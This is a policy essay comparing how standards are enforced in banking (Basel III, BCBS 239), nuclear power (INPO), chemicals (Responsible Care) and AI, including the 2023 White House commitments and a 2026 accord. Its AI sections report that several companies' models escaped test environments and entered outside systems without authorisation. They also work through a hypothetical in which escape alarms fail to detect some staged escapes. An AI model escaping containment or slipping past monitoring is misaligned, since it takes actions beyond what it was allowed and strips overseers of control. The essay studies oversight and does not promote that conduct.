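Counting those corrections would probably overstate the programme's effect, because a country may correct minor wording during a review and leave an expensive exemption alone. It may also have already planned some of the amendments. But a country that expects a review may write better rules from the start, and a list of amendments would not include that benefit. A fair estimate would have to compare similar gaps in countries that faced a review at different times.

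Reviews of the 2017 package began only in 2025. The Committee has added some pressure on countries that have not finished their rules. If a country has not published final rules for every relevant part of the package by a set assessment date, it receives the grade "non-compliant" by default. Once the country publishes its rules, the Committee replaces that grade with "to be determined" until the review is complete. A country can therefore escape the default grade by publishing rules that depart from the standard, at least until the assessors review them.

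RCAP also does not assess whether banks follow the rules, so even the top grade does not show that any bank is applying them. Assessors are not expected to verify what banks do if the national text is in line with the standard. Nor do they judge how well the country's supervisors work, because a separate programme run by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank covers supervision.

The Financial Stability Board runs its own peer reviews, which its member countries have committed to undergo. Some examine a single country, and others compare how all members handle one subject, such as bankers' pay. The reviews can assess how well a policy works in addition to the text of the rules. Their reports make recommendations but, unlike RCAP, do not give an overall compliance grade. The lack of a grade may encourage officials to speak more openly about weaknesses, but it makes it harder for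 outsiders to compare countries.

### Delay by governments and delay by firms

Basel III and BCBS 239 were both years late, but at different stages. A standard can be delayed because governments don't put it into national rules by the agreed date, or because firms don't meet requirements that already apply to them. The EU's main Basel III rules took effect three years after the date agreed in 2017, and banks had to use them from the first day. With BCBS 239, most of the delay came from the banks, only two of which fully complied by 2022.

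Detailed rules mainly reduce delay by firms. Once the EU's package was in force, a bank had to report a capital ratio calculated by the prescribed method, and could not spend ten years discussing with its supervisor what the floor meant. A bank whose ratio falls too low also faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. Supervisors hardly ever imposed such limits over poor risk data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing a calculation is easier than rebuilding the databases that supply it, and the floor's slow phase-in gave banks extra time to find the capital.

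Detailed rules do much less to reduce delay by governments, and may make it worse. When a rule sets a number, banks can estimate what it will cost them before it becomes law and lobby for a lower number. Much of the argument over a principle comes later, which may be why governments agree on principles more easily. But capital requirements affect banks' profits more directly than data standards do, so banks would probably have fought hard over Basel III even if it had been vaguer.

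A government's delay can also cause delay inside firms. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, May 2026) reported that the American proposal had no deadline for implementation, and that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get resources to begin their projects. Those teams already had detailed formulas to work from. A date may therefore matter more than precise wording for getting a budget, which fits the ECB's experience with climate risk.

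Banks can misapply even a precise formula. In its priorities for 2026–28, the ECB reported that its targeted reviews and inspections had commonly found material faults in banks' use of the standard formulas. Banks had put loans in the wrong category, given them the wrong risk weight or valued collateral incorrectly, and their risk control staff had not always caught the mistakes.

Suppose a bank has lent 1 billion to land developers. The Basel formulas generally give such loans a risk weight of 150 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for loans to an ordinary company without a credit rating. If the bank records the developers as ordinary companies, it counts 1 billion of risk-weighted assets instead of 1.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 10 per cent, it holds 100 million against these loans when it should hold 150 million.

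Poor data systems make such errors more likely, so banks' slow progress on BCBS 239 can also weaken their compliance with Basel III. But an inspector who opens the developers' loan files can show that the weight is wrong and calculate the missing 50 million, whereas no similar check can settle whether a risk report was timely. Inspectors still have to examine the files, and the ECB acknowledged that its past reviews in this area had been somewhat limited. It planned closer checks because the output floor makes the standard formulas matter even for banks that use their own models.

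## Peer review among companies: nuclear power, chemicals and AI

Companies can review one another, as the Basel Committee's member countries do, and two industries tried this after disasters. American nuclear operators set up an inspectorate that graded every plant, whereas chemical manufacturers adopted a code and let each company judge its own progress. AI developers have some of the same reasons to try peer review. No supervisor like the ECB oversees most of their safety commitments, and few outsiders know the technology as well as a company's competitors do.

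### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

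The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the scheme in 2011, when it was looking for a model for the oil industry. INPO then covered 66 sites, with 104 reactors and 26 utilities, and inspected each site every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the site. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for that inspection only. None of these temporary members may come from the utility under inspection.
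2. The team spends two weeks on site. It examines operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watches operators handle simulated emergencies.
3. It takes a week to write its report, and sometimes another to go through it with INPO's president.
4. The plant replies with the corrections it plans. INPO watches the worst plants most closely and arranges help from other utilities.

INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists. Its aim, "to promote excellence", is at least as broad as anything in BCBS 239, but it grades every plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

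INPO gave about 40 per cent of sites a rating of 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The operators' mutual insurer also charges less for plants with better grades. It may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. No operator had ever left INPO, and the insurer requires operators to belong to it or show equivalent oversight.

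A second insurance arrangement gives operators a reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners make equal payments to fund part of the cover for public damage from a nuclear accident. Suppose 100 owners with one reactor each share a $10 billion loss, so each pays $100 million. If one owner could have prevented the accident by spending $200 million, that would have saved the owner only $100 million, but it would have saved the other 99 a total of $9.9 billion. The others therefore have good reason to press that owner to spend the money. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, concluded that payments based on each reactor's risk would make plants safer than equal payments, because a careless owner would then bear more of the cost.

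Inspection on this scale is expensive. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. INPO matched the industry's salaries so that its roughly 400 staff would know as much as the people they inspected. It has since added continuous monitoring. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes indicators that let a utility compare its own reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. INPO can issue a formal finding based on either this monitoring or an inspection.

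### The regulator behind the inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, does its own inspections. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on duty. INPO was dissatisfied with the utility's response and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the utility submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

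The oil spill commission presents the case as the moment when INPO earned its authority. The case also shows how long a poor performer could resist its peers. More than three years passed between the first reports and the change of management, and a public agency had to close the plant in the meantime.

James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, said that it works partly because it is independent of its board, its members and the regulator. That independence is limited, because most of the board are chief executives of utilities that INPO inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, and has criticised both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too leniently.

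### Reactor safety after 1979

American reactors became more reliable. According to the NRC, they had about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985, and by 2007 the average number had fallen nearly tenfold. These shutdowns matter for safety because a sudden stop puts heavy stress on equipment and relies on protective systems that may fail.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. Their data imply about 10 unplanned outages per year of running time in 1976–79, 7.5 in 1980–85 and 4 in 1986–91. After allowing for differences between reactors and for the timing of refuelling and repairs, they found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985, although the raw rates suggest a steady decline. The fall was concentrated at the plants that had been worst before the accident, and most of the others did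 not improve significantly.

We would expect this pattern if chief executives put pressure on the weakest plants. But some plants with very bad early records would probably have improved anyway, because part of a bad record is bad luck. The timing suggests that even a well-funded scheme, founded within months of a frightening accident, may need more than six years to produce most of its effect.

INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement. After Three Mile Island the NRC demanded better control rooms and more training, inspected more often and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants shut for years. Under pressure from both bodies, the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. David and colleagues wrote that the improvement followed efforts led by the NRC. Every operator joined INPO almost at once, so there are no non-members to compare them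 with.

Financial incentives may also have improved safety. About half of American reactors later passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies, which lose sales whenever a reactor stops. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these transfers. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller and less significant effect. Ownership therefore looks like a weak rival explanation, and it cannot account for the improvement of the 1980s because the transfers came later.

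### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

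The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It specified the activities companies had to organise but not the results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy this requirement by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

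Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

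The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of each size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more.

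Members started out dirtier than similar firms and improved more slowly. The gap in annual improvement was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. However, this method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement than that membership slowed it.

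The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1989 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. Membership may have shielded firms from outside pressure, which then fell on non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in the early years, or already made the easiest cuts.

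The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants a year.

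Firms under pressure from pollution regulators were more likely to join Responsible Care, and the larger figure assumes that this pressure affected accidents in no other way. If it also made managers more careful in general, the figure includes some of the regulators' effect. Still, both estimates are in the same direction, and an industry that organised itself after Bhopal may well have tried harder to prevent explosions than to reduce routine emissions.

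### What certification added

The association strengthened its checks in stages, which Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. In 1996 it introduced a voluntary review by peers. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. King and Lenox's findings helped to bring this about, according to a government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

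Outside certification, which critics of self-regulation usually ask for, had little measurable effect here. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change to outside certification and found no discernible effect on emissions. Their data covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

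The scope of the audits probably explains much of this. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting targets and checking progress, but the standard did not set a level of emissions, so a company could choose an easy target, meet it and keep its certificate. Certification also had less to add as the law expanded. By 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

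The American Chemistry Council reports that its members had about 26 per cent fewer distribution incidents in 2024 than in 2017, although the volume they shipped rose. Because the figures cover only members, we cannot tell from them whether the programme caused the improvement.

### Why nuclear operators pressed harder

One possible explanation is that nuclear companies knew they would all suffer from one company's accident. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". But chemical companies had a similar problem. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed.

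A shared fate therefore helps to explain why both industries organised, but not why only one sent in inspectors. It can even favour a weak scheme, because a competitor's pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect with a code and good publicity. Barnett and King's result is consistent with the disappointing emissions figures, since the programme may have reassured investors and the public more than it changed the factories.

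The industries also differed in size and competition. INPO had a few dozen members at most, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility risked losing little business by lending an engineer to another plant or explaining its own mistakes. There were far more chemical firms, and most did not join the association.

King and Lenox emphasized the role of the NRC, which could punish a plant that ignored its peers. They suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". The later certification studies qualify this idea, since outsiders who examine only management systems may change little. INPO's teams, by contrast, watched people work, and a bad grade could cost a utility money or lead the NRC to withdraw its permission to operate.

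We cannot tell from two cases which difference mattered most. The comparison is also uneven, because the nuclear evidence is about shutdowns, while the worst results for Responsible Care are about pollution. Peach Bottom is the best evidence of the regulator's role, because inspections, letters and embarrassment had all failed there before the NRC closed the plant.

### Peer review among AI developers

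AI developers have an industry body and have tried testing one another's models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. INPO similarly circulates lessons from one plant to the others, without naming the plant. But the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and in 2024 they included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

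OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks, but that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own or better overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more errors.

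| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | 2025 exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a company | Permanent inspectors and staff of other utilities | Nobody | Researchers at one competitor |
| What they examine | People, equipment and management, on site | – | Released models, remotely |
| How often | Every two years, with monitoring in between | – | Once, with no schedule for repeating it |
| Overall grade | 1 to 5 | None | None |
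| Who sees the results | Chief executives, the insurer and, for serious faults, the regulator | – | The public |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible shutdown | – | Bad publicity |

The exchange was more open than anything INPO does. Outsiders could read and compare both sets of results, and Anthropic published findings that favoured a competitor. However, both companies had released newer models by the time the results came out. The tests also could not show whether either company followed its own safety procedures, protected its models from theft or had ever delayed a release because of a bad result. An inspector would have to read internal records and question staff to find that out.

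Competition makes such visits harder to arrange than they were for nuclear utilities. A team from another developer might see unreleased models and training methods worth billions of dollars and have a commercial reason to find fault. The oil spill commission foresaw similar difficulties over trade secrets and antitrust law in offshore drilling, but still recommended a safety institute with its own expert staff, separate from the industry's lobbying body. AI developers could likewise reduce the risk to their secrets by relying more on permanent inspectors than INPO does and less on staff borrowed from competitors.

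Inspectors would also need to know what good practice looks like. American reactors use a small number of established designs, so an engineer from one plant can usefully judge another plant. AI developers change their models every few months and have not agreed on which tests matter. A grade given now would depend heavily on the inspectors' judgment, and a developer could dispute a bad grade more easily than a utility could.

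The greatest difference is what happens after a bad review. No American regulator licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, and no insurer makes peer review a condition of coverage for the whole industry. A developer that did badly in an exchange like the one in 2025 could decline to take part in the next one.

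## White House AI commitments of 2023 and 2026

AI developers have promised more to governments than to one another. They have twice made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, in 2023 under President Biden and in September 2026 under President Trump. Researchers have had time to study what companies did about the 2023 commitments. The first deadlines under the 2026 accord fall on 31 December 2026.

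### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The table's right-hand column gives the number of yes-or-no questions researchers later used to test each one.

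| Commitment | What each company promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have its own staff and outside experts probe its models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | 3 |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum for doing so | 4 |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff | 3 |
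| Outside reports of faults | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | 2 |
| Marking of AI content | Develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests of each major new model | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | Give priority to research on problems such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
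| Society's greatest challenges | Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 |

These commitments are principles. The companies promised "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming, for example, but the text does not specify how much testing is required or what result would stop a release. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the research organisation GovAI pointed out that the commitments do not explain how red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model. A company could discover that its model gave serious help to weapon-makers, release it anyway and still have kept its promise on red-teaming. It would then have to publish its safety tests, but only as far as it could do so responsibly.

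The scope of the commitments was also narrow at first. Where they mentioned particular models, the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. For example, if the best model on the market scores 80 on some overall measure of ability, and a company whose best model scores 50 releases one that scores 65, only the September version would cover the new model.

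The September version was looser in other ways. Companies had to pay attention to each type of risk only "where relevant" to the model, and to share information only as far as privacy laws, regulations and their contracts allowed. The contract exception could matter because a company has a say in what its contracts allow.

The White House announced that the companies were making the commitments immediately, but it set no deadline for any of the work and appointed nobody to check it. It called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

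### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The text did not define what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025, wrote their own criteria. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on words from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. The study worked as follows:

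1. The researchers collected each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, including technical reports, policies and blog posts. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed, and ignored leaks and press reports.
2. Two of them independently gave the company 1 or 0 on each indicator. A 1 meant that its publications contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.
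3. Where the two scorers disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and agreed on a score.

The commitment on risks to society shows how much they had to supply. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". They also commit to advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and working to manage the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues turned this sentence into four questions:

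- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

The promise to manage AI's risks, arguably the most important part of the sentence, did not get a question of its own.

Each question still needed a threshold. In a longer, earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say they judged trust and safety teams by whether a company had a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. On protecting children, they accepted any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers came to doubt whether commitments this broad mean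 anything.

The researchers had broken the commitments into yes-or-no questions, but the two scorers, who had worked on the same project, initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments and in how they applied to each company. A company and a regulator with opposing interests would probably have disagreed more often.

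### What the companies' scores mean

The average score in the published version was 54 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (4). Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned eight of the 48 points available to all 16 companies.

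A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, since a full description of its defences could help a thief. Some signatories also largely do not develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect.

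The need for secrecy only partly excuses companies for not disclosing how they protect their model weights. For each of the three points on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn it, so companies can apparently disclose something without giving their defences away. For example, only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

Some scores were too generous. In the earlier version, companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI content, partly because many made no audio or image models and received the points by default. The overall average in that version was 52 per cent, but would have been about 46 per cent without the four questions on marking.

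The researchers relied entirely on what companies wrote about themselves, so no score shows that an outsider had confirmed a company's practice. A published policy can show that a company has adopted a commitment and perhaps specified it, and a published test report is some evidence that the company follows it in practice. The researchers also found that some companies claimed too much. Meta counted the public release of information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited its bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Similarly, some banks thought they had finished implementing BCBS 239, but their supervisors disagreed.

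MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories a year after they made the commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who report faults. The two inquiries used different methods, but Wang and colleagues considered the findings largely consistent.

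Neither inquiry shows that the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, took the top six places in the study. In the earlier version, the July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 42.5 per cent. The July group had two more months to act, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted its members' businesses better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, and none earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. We would expect that pattern if companies mostly did what suited them anyway.

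Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Precision.** A commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show completion.
- **Targeting.** It should fit the individual company or the company's role in producing AI, instead of applying the same words to a model developer and a firm that mainly uses other companies' models.
- **Public verification.** Companies should account for what they have done, for example in a report six months later that lists their actions under each commitment.

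The case for public verification is the strongest, because the study was limited by what companies chose to publish. Precise wording would make companies easier to judge, but it might not make them act. The commitment on model weights was one of the more concrete of the eight, since it specified limiting access to staff who needed it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Companies still scored lowest on it. Banks also gave themselves their lowest ratings on one of the more concrete requirements of BCBS 239, the consistent naming of data. The AI companies may instead have scored low because they kept their measures secret, but that would not explain the banks' ratings, which were reported to their supervisors.

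### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

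Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links part of the accord's wording to a series of recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

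Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the one-page text. It commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
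2. **An internal checking team.** The company gives a team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company corrects any faults.
3. **An outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from those who check them, and makes sure that the company corrects any faults.

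Suppose a company tests its models on computers that should have no route to the internet, and an alarm sounds if a model finds a way out. The checking team stages 50 escapes, and the alarm detects 45. An outside auditor stages another 50 using different methods, and the alarm detects 35. The board committee reads both reports and tells managers to repair the alarm. The company has now used all four layers. But the accord does not specify whether 35 out of 50 is good enough, how soon the company must repair the alarm, or whether it may release the model in the meantime.

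The accord also had no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the new accord, although both had joined the first group in 2023 and ranked among the top six in the study of those commitments. The list of signatures does not show whether they declined or the White House left them out. Five of the 16 companies from 2023 signed the new accord, along with xAI, which had not signed in 2023.

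| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Subject | Eight areas, from red-teaming to climate change | Internal controls and three kinds of check on them |
| Who checks | Nobody | A team inside the company, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board |
| What companies must publish | Reports on major new models | Nothing at first, and a roadmap under the December schedule |
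| Dates | None | None at first, and five since December |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Link to future law | A first step towards binding obligations | Law "may make sense" over time |

The accord addresses a weakness of the 2023 commitments, which gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them. But none of the accord's four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft, the area where companies had scored lowest, or marking AI-generated content, both of which the 2023 commitments covered. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the 2023 commitments, so companies can still claim to follow them. Several companies made separate safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The accord requires auditors to examine only the controls it describes, so they need not check any of these earlier promises.

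According to its text, the accord should give the public confidence in the technology, but it does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds. A company could therefore undergo a thorough audit and still disclose less than it promised to report in 2023. Nuclear operators also keep their inspection grades private, but their inspectors tell the federal regulator about serious problems at particular plants. The accord does not require auditors to report to anyone outside the company.

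### The schedule of 3 December

The White House added dates two months later. On 3 December 2026 its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met representatives of the companies to discuss how they would carry out the accord. The White House then announced five steps, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord lists xAI, but the announcement instead lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. The right-hand column below shows how far through the four stages of implementation completing each step would take a company.

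| Date | Step | Stage it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Partly specified, because named staff have responsibility |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Partly specified, because the auditor has not yet confirmed anything |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Adopted in name, or specified if the roadmap includes tasks, dates and pass marks |
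| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Specified, if the standards define failure |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Specified, with some evidence of running practice if the committee examines records |

A company could therefore complete every step on time after specifying its controls on paper, without showing that they work. This is a reasonable place to start, and the European Central Bank's climate campaign also began with a limited first task and a deadline. But the central bank could respond to a missed deadline with a binding order and a daily penalty, while the White House announced no consequence for a company that misses one.

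The steps are also described more loosely than in the accord. In September the companies agreed to have a team and an outside auditor assess whether their controls worked. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety". A developer could call the researchers who already test its models the internal team, and make an outside group that tests its models the auditor. Neither would necessarily examine whether the company's alarms, access limits and reporting procedures work.

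The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still, because the companies say only that they "will aim" to hold it. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor has one month to learn how the company works, test its controls and write a report before the meeting, which is very little time at a large developer. Directors who meet in January will probably have to rely on what managers tell them, much as the Basel Committee relied on banks' ratings of themselves in its first reports.

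Outsiders can directly check only one of the five steps, by looking for the roadmap. For the other four, they depend on announcements from the companies or the White House. To make the hiring of its auditor credible, a company could name the firm, describe what the auditor may examine and disclose who can end the auditor's contract.

Several parts of the accord still have no date:

- when the controls have to be in operation;
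- when the auditor has to start work, finish it and report;
- when the company has to correct the faults that the auditor or the internal team finds;
- when the audit and the board's review have to take place again;
- when the companies have to agree on updated common standards.

The most important omission is a deadline for completing the audit. Until an auditor reports, nobody outside the company has confirmed anything, and under the present schedule a company could hire an auditor in December 2026 and still have no report years later without missing a deadline. Unlike an audit required by statute, this one also lets the company decide how much the auditor may see.

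### Arguments about the accord

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Huang argued that safety does not conflict with innovation because it earns trust. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg also stressed public confidence. None of them is neutral, since Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and the executives run companies that such rules would govern.

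The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more qualified endorsement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways because it sets out a path towards self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Wang and colleagues, who criticized the 2023 commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. Voluntary measures can also move quickly. If the companies keep to the schedule, all six will have an auditor about three months after signing.

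Critics object that companies should not police themselves. Basu describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and its reference to future law as vague. He calls it Washington's answer to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also sees it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slower development among the signatories, told reporters it was only "a start".

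A New York Times report from the day of the signing illustrates the critics' concern. It said that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, and a new internal team would not have helped unless somebody with authority over the executives had listened to it. The accord's board committee could supply that authority, depending on who sits on it and whether the internal team can reach it without going through the executives, but the accord does not settle either question.

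The outside audit may also achieve less than its supporters expect. Outside certification of chemical companies' management systems under Responsible Care had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. The accord goes somewhat further by requiring auditors to assess whether controls operate as intended. But each company still designs the controls and decides what they should achieve, so a developer could pass its audit with a working alarm that covers only one of the ways a model might escape.

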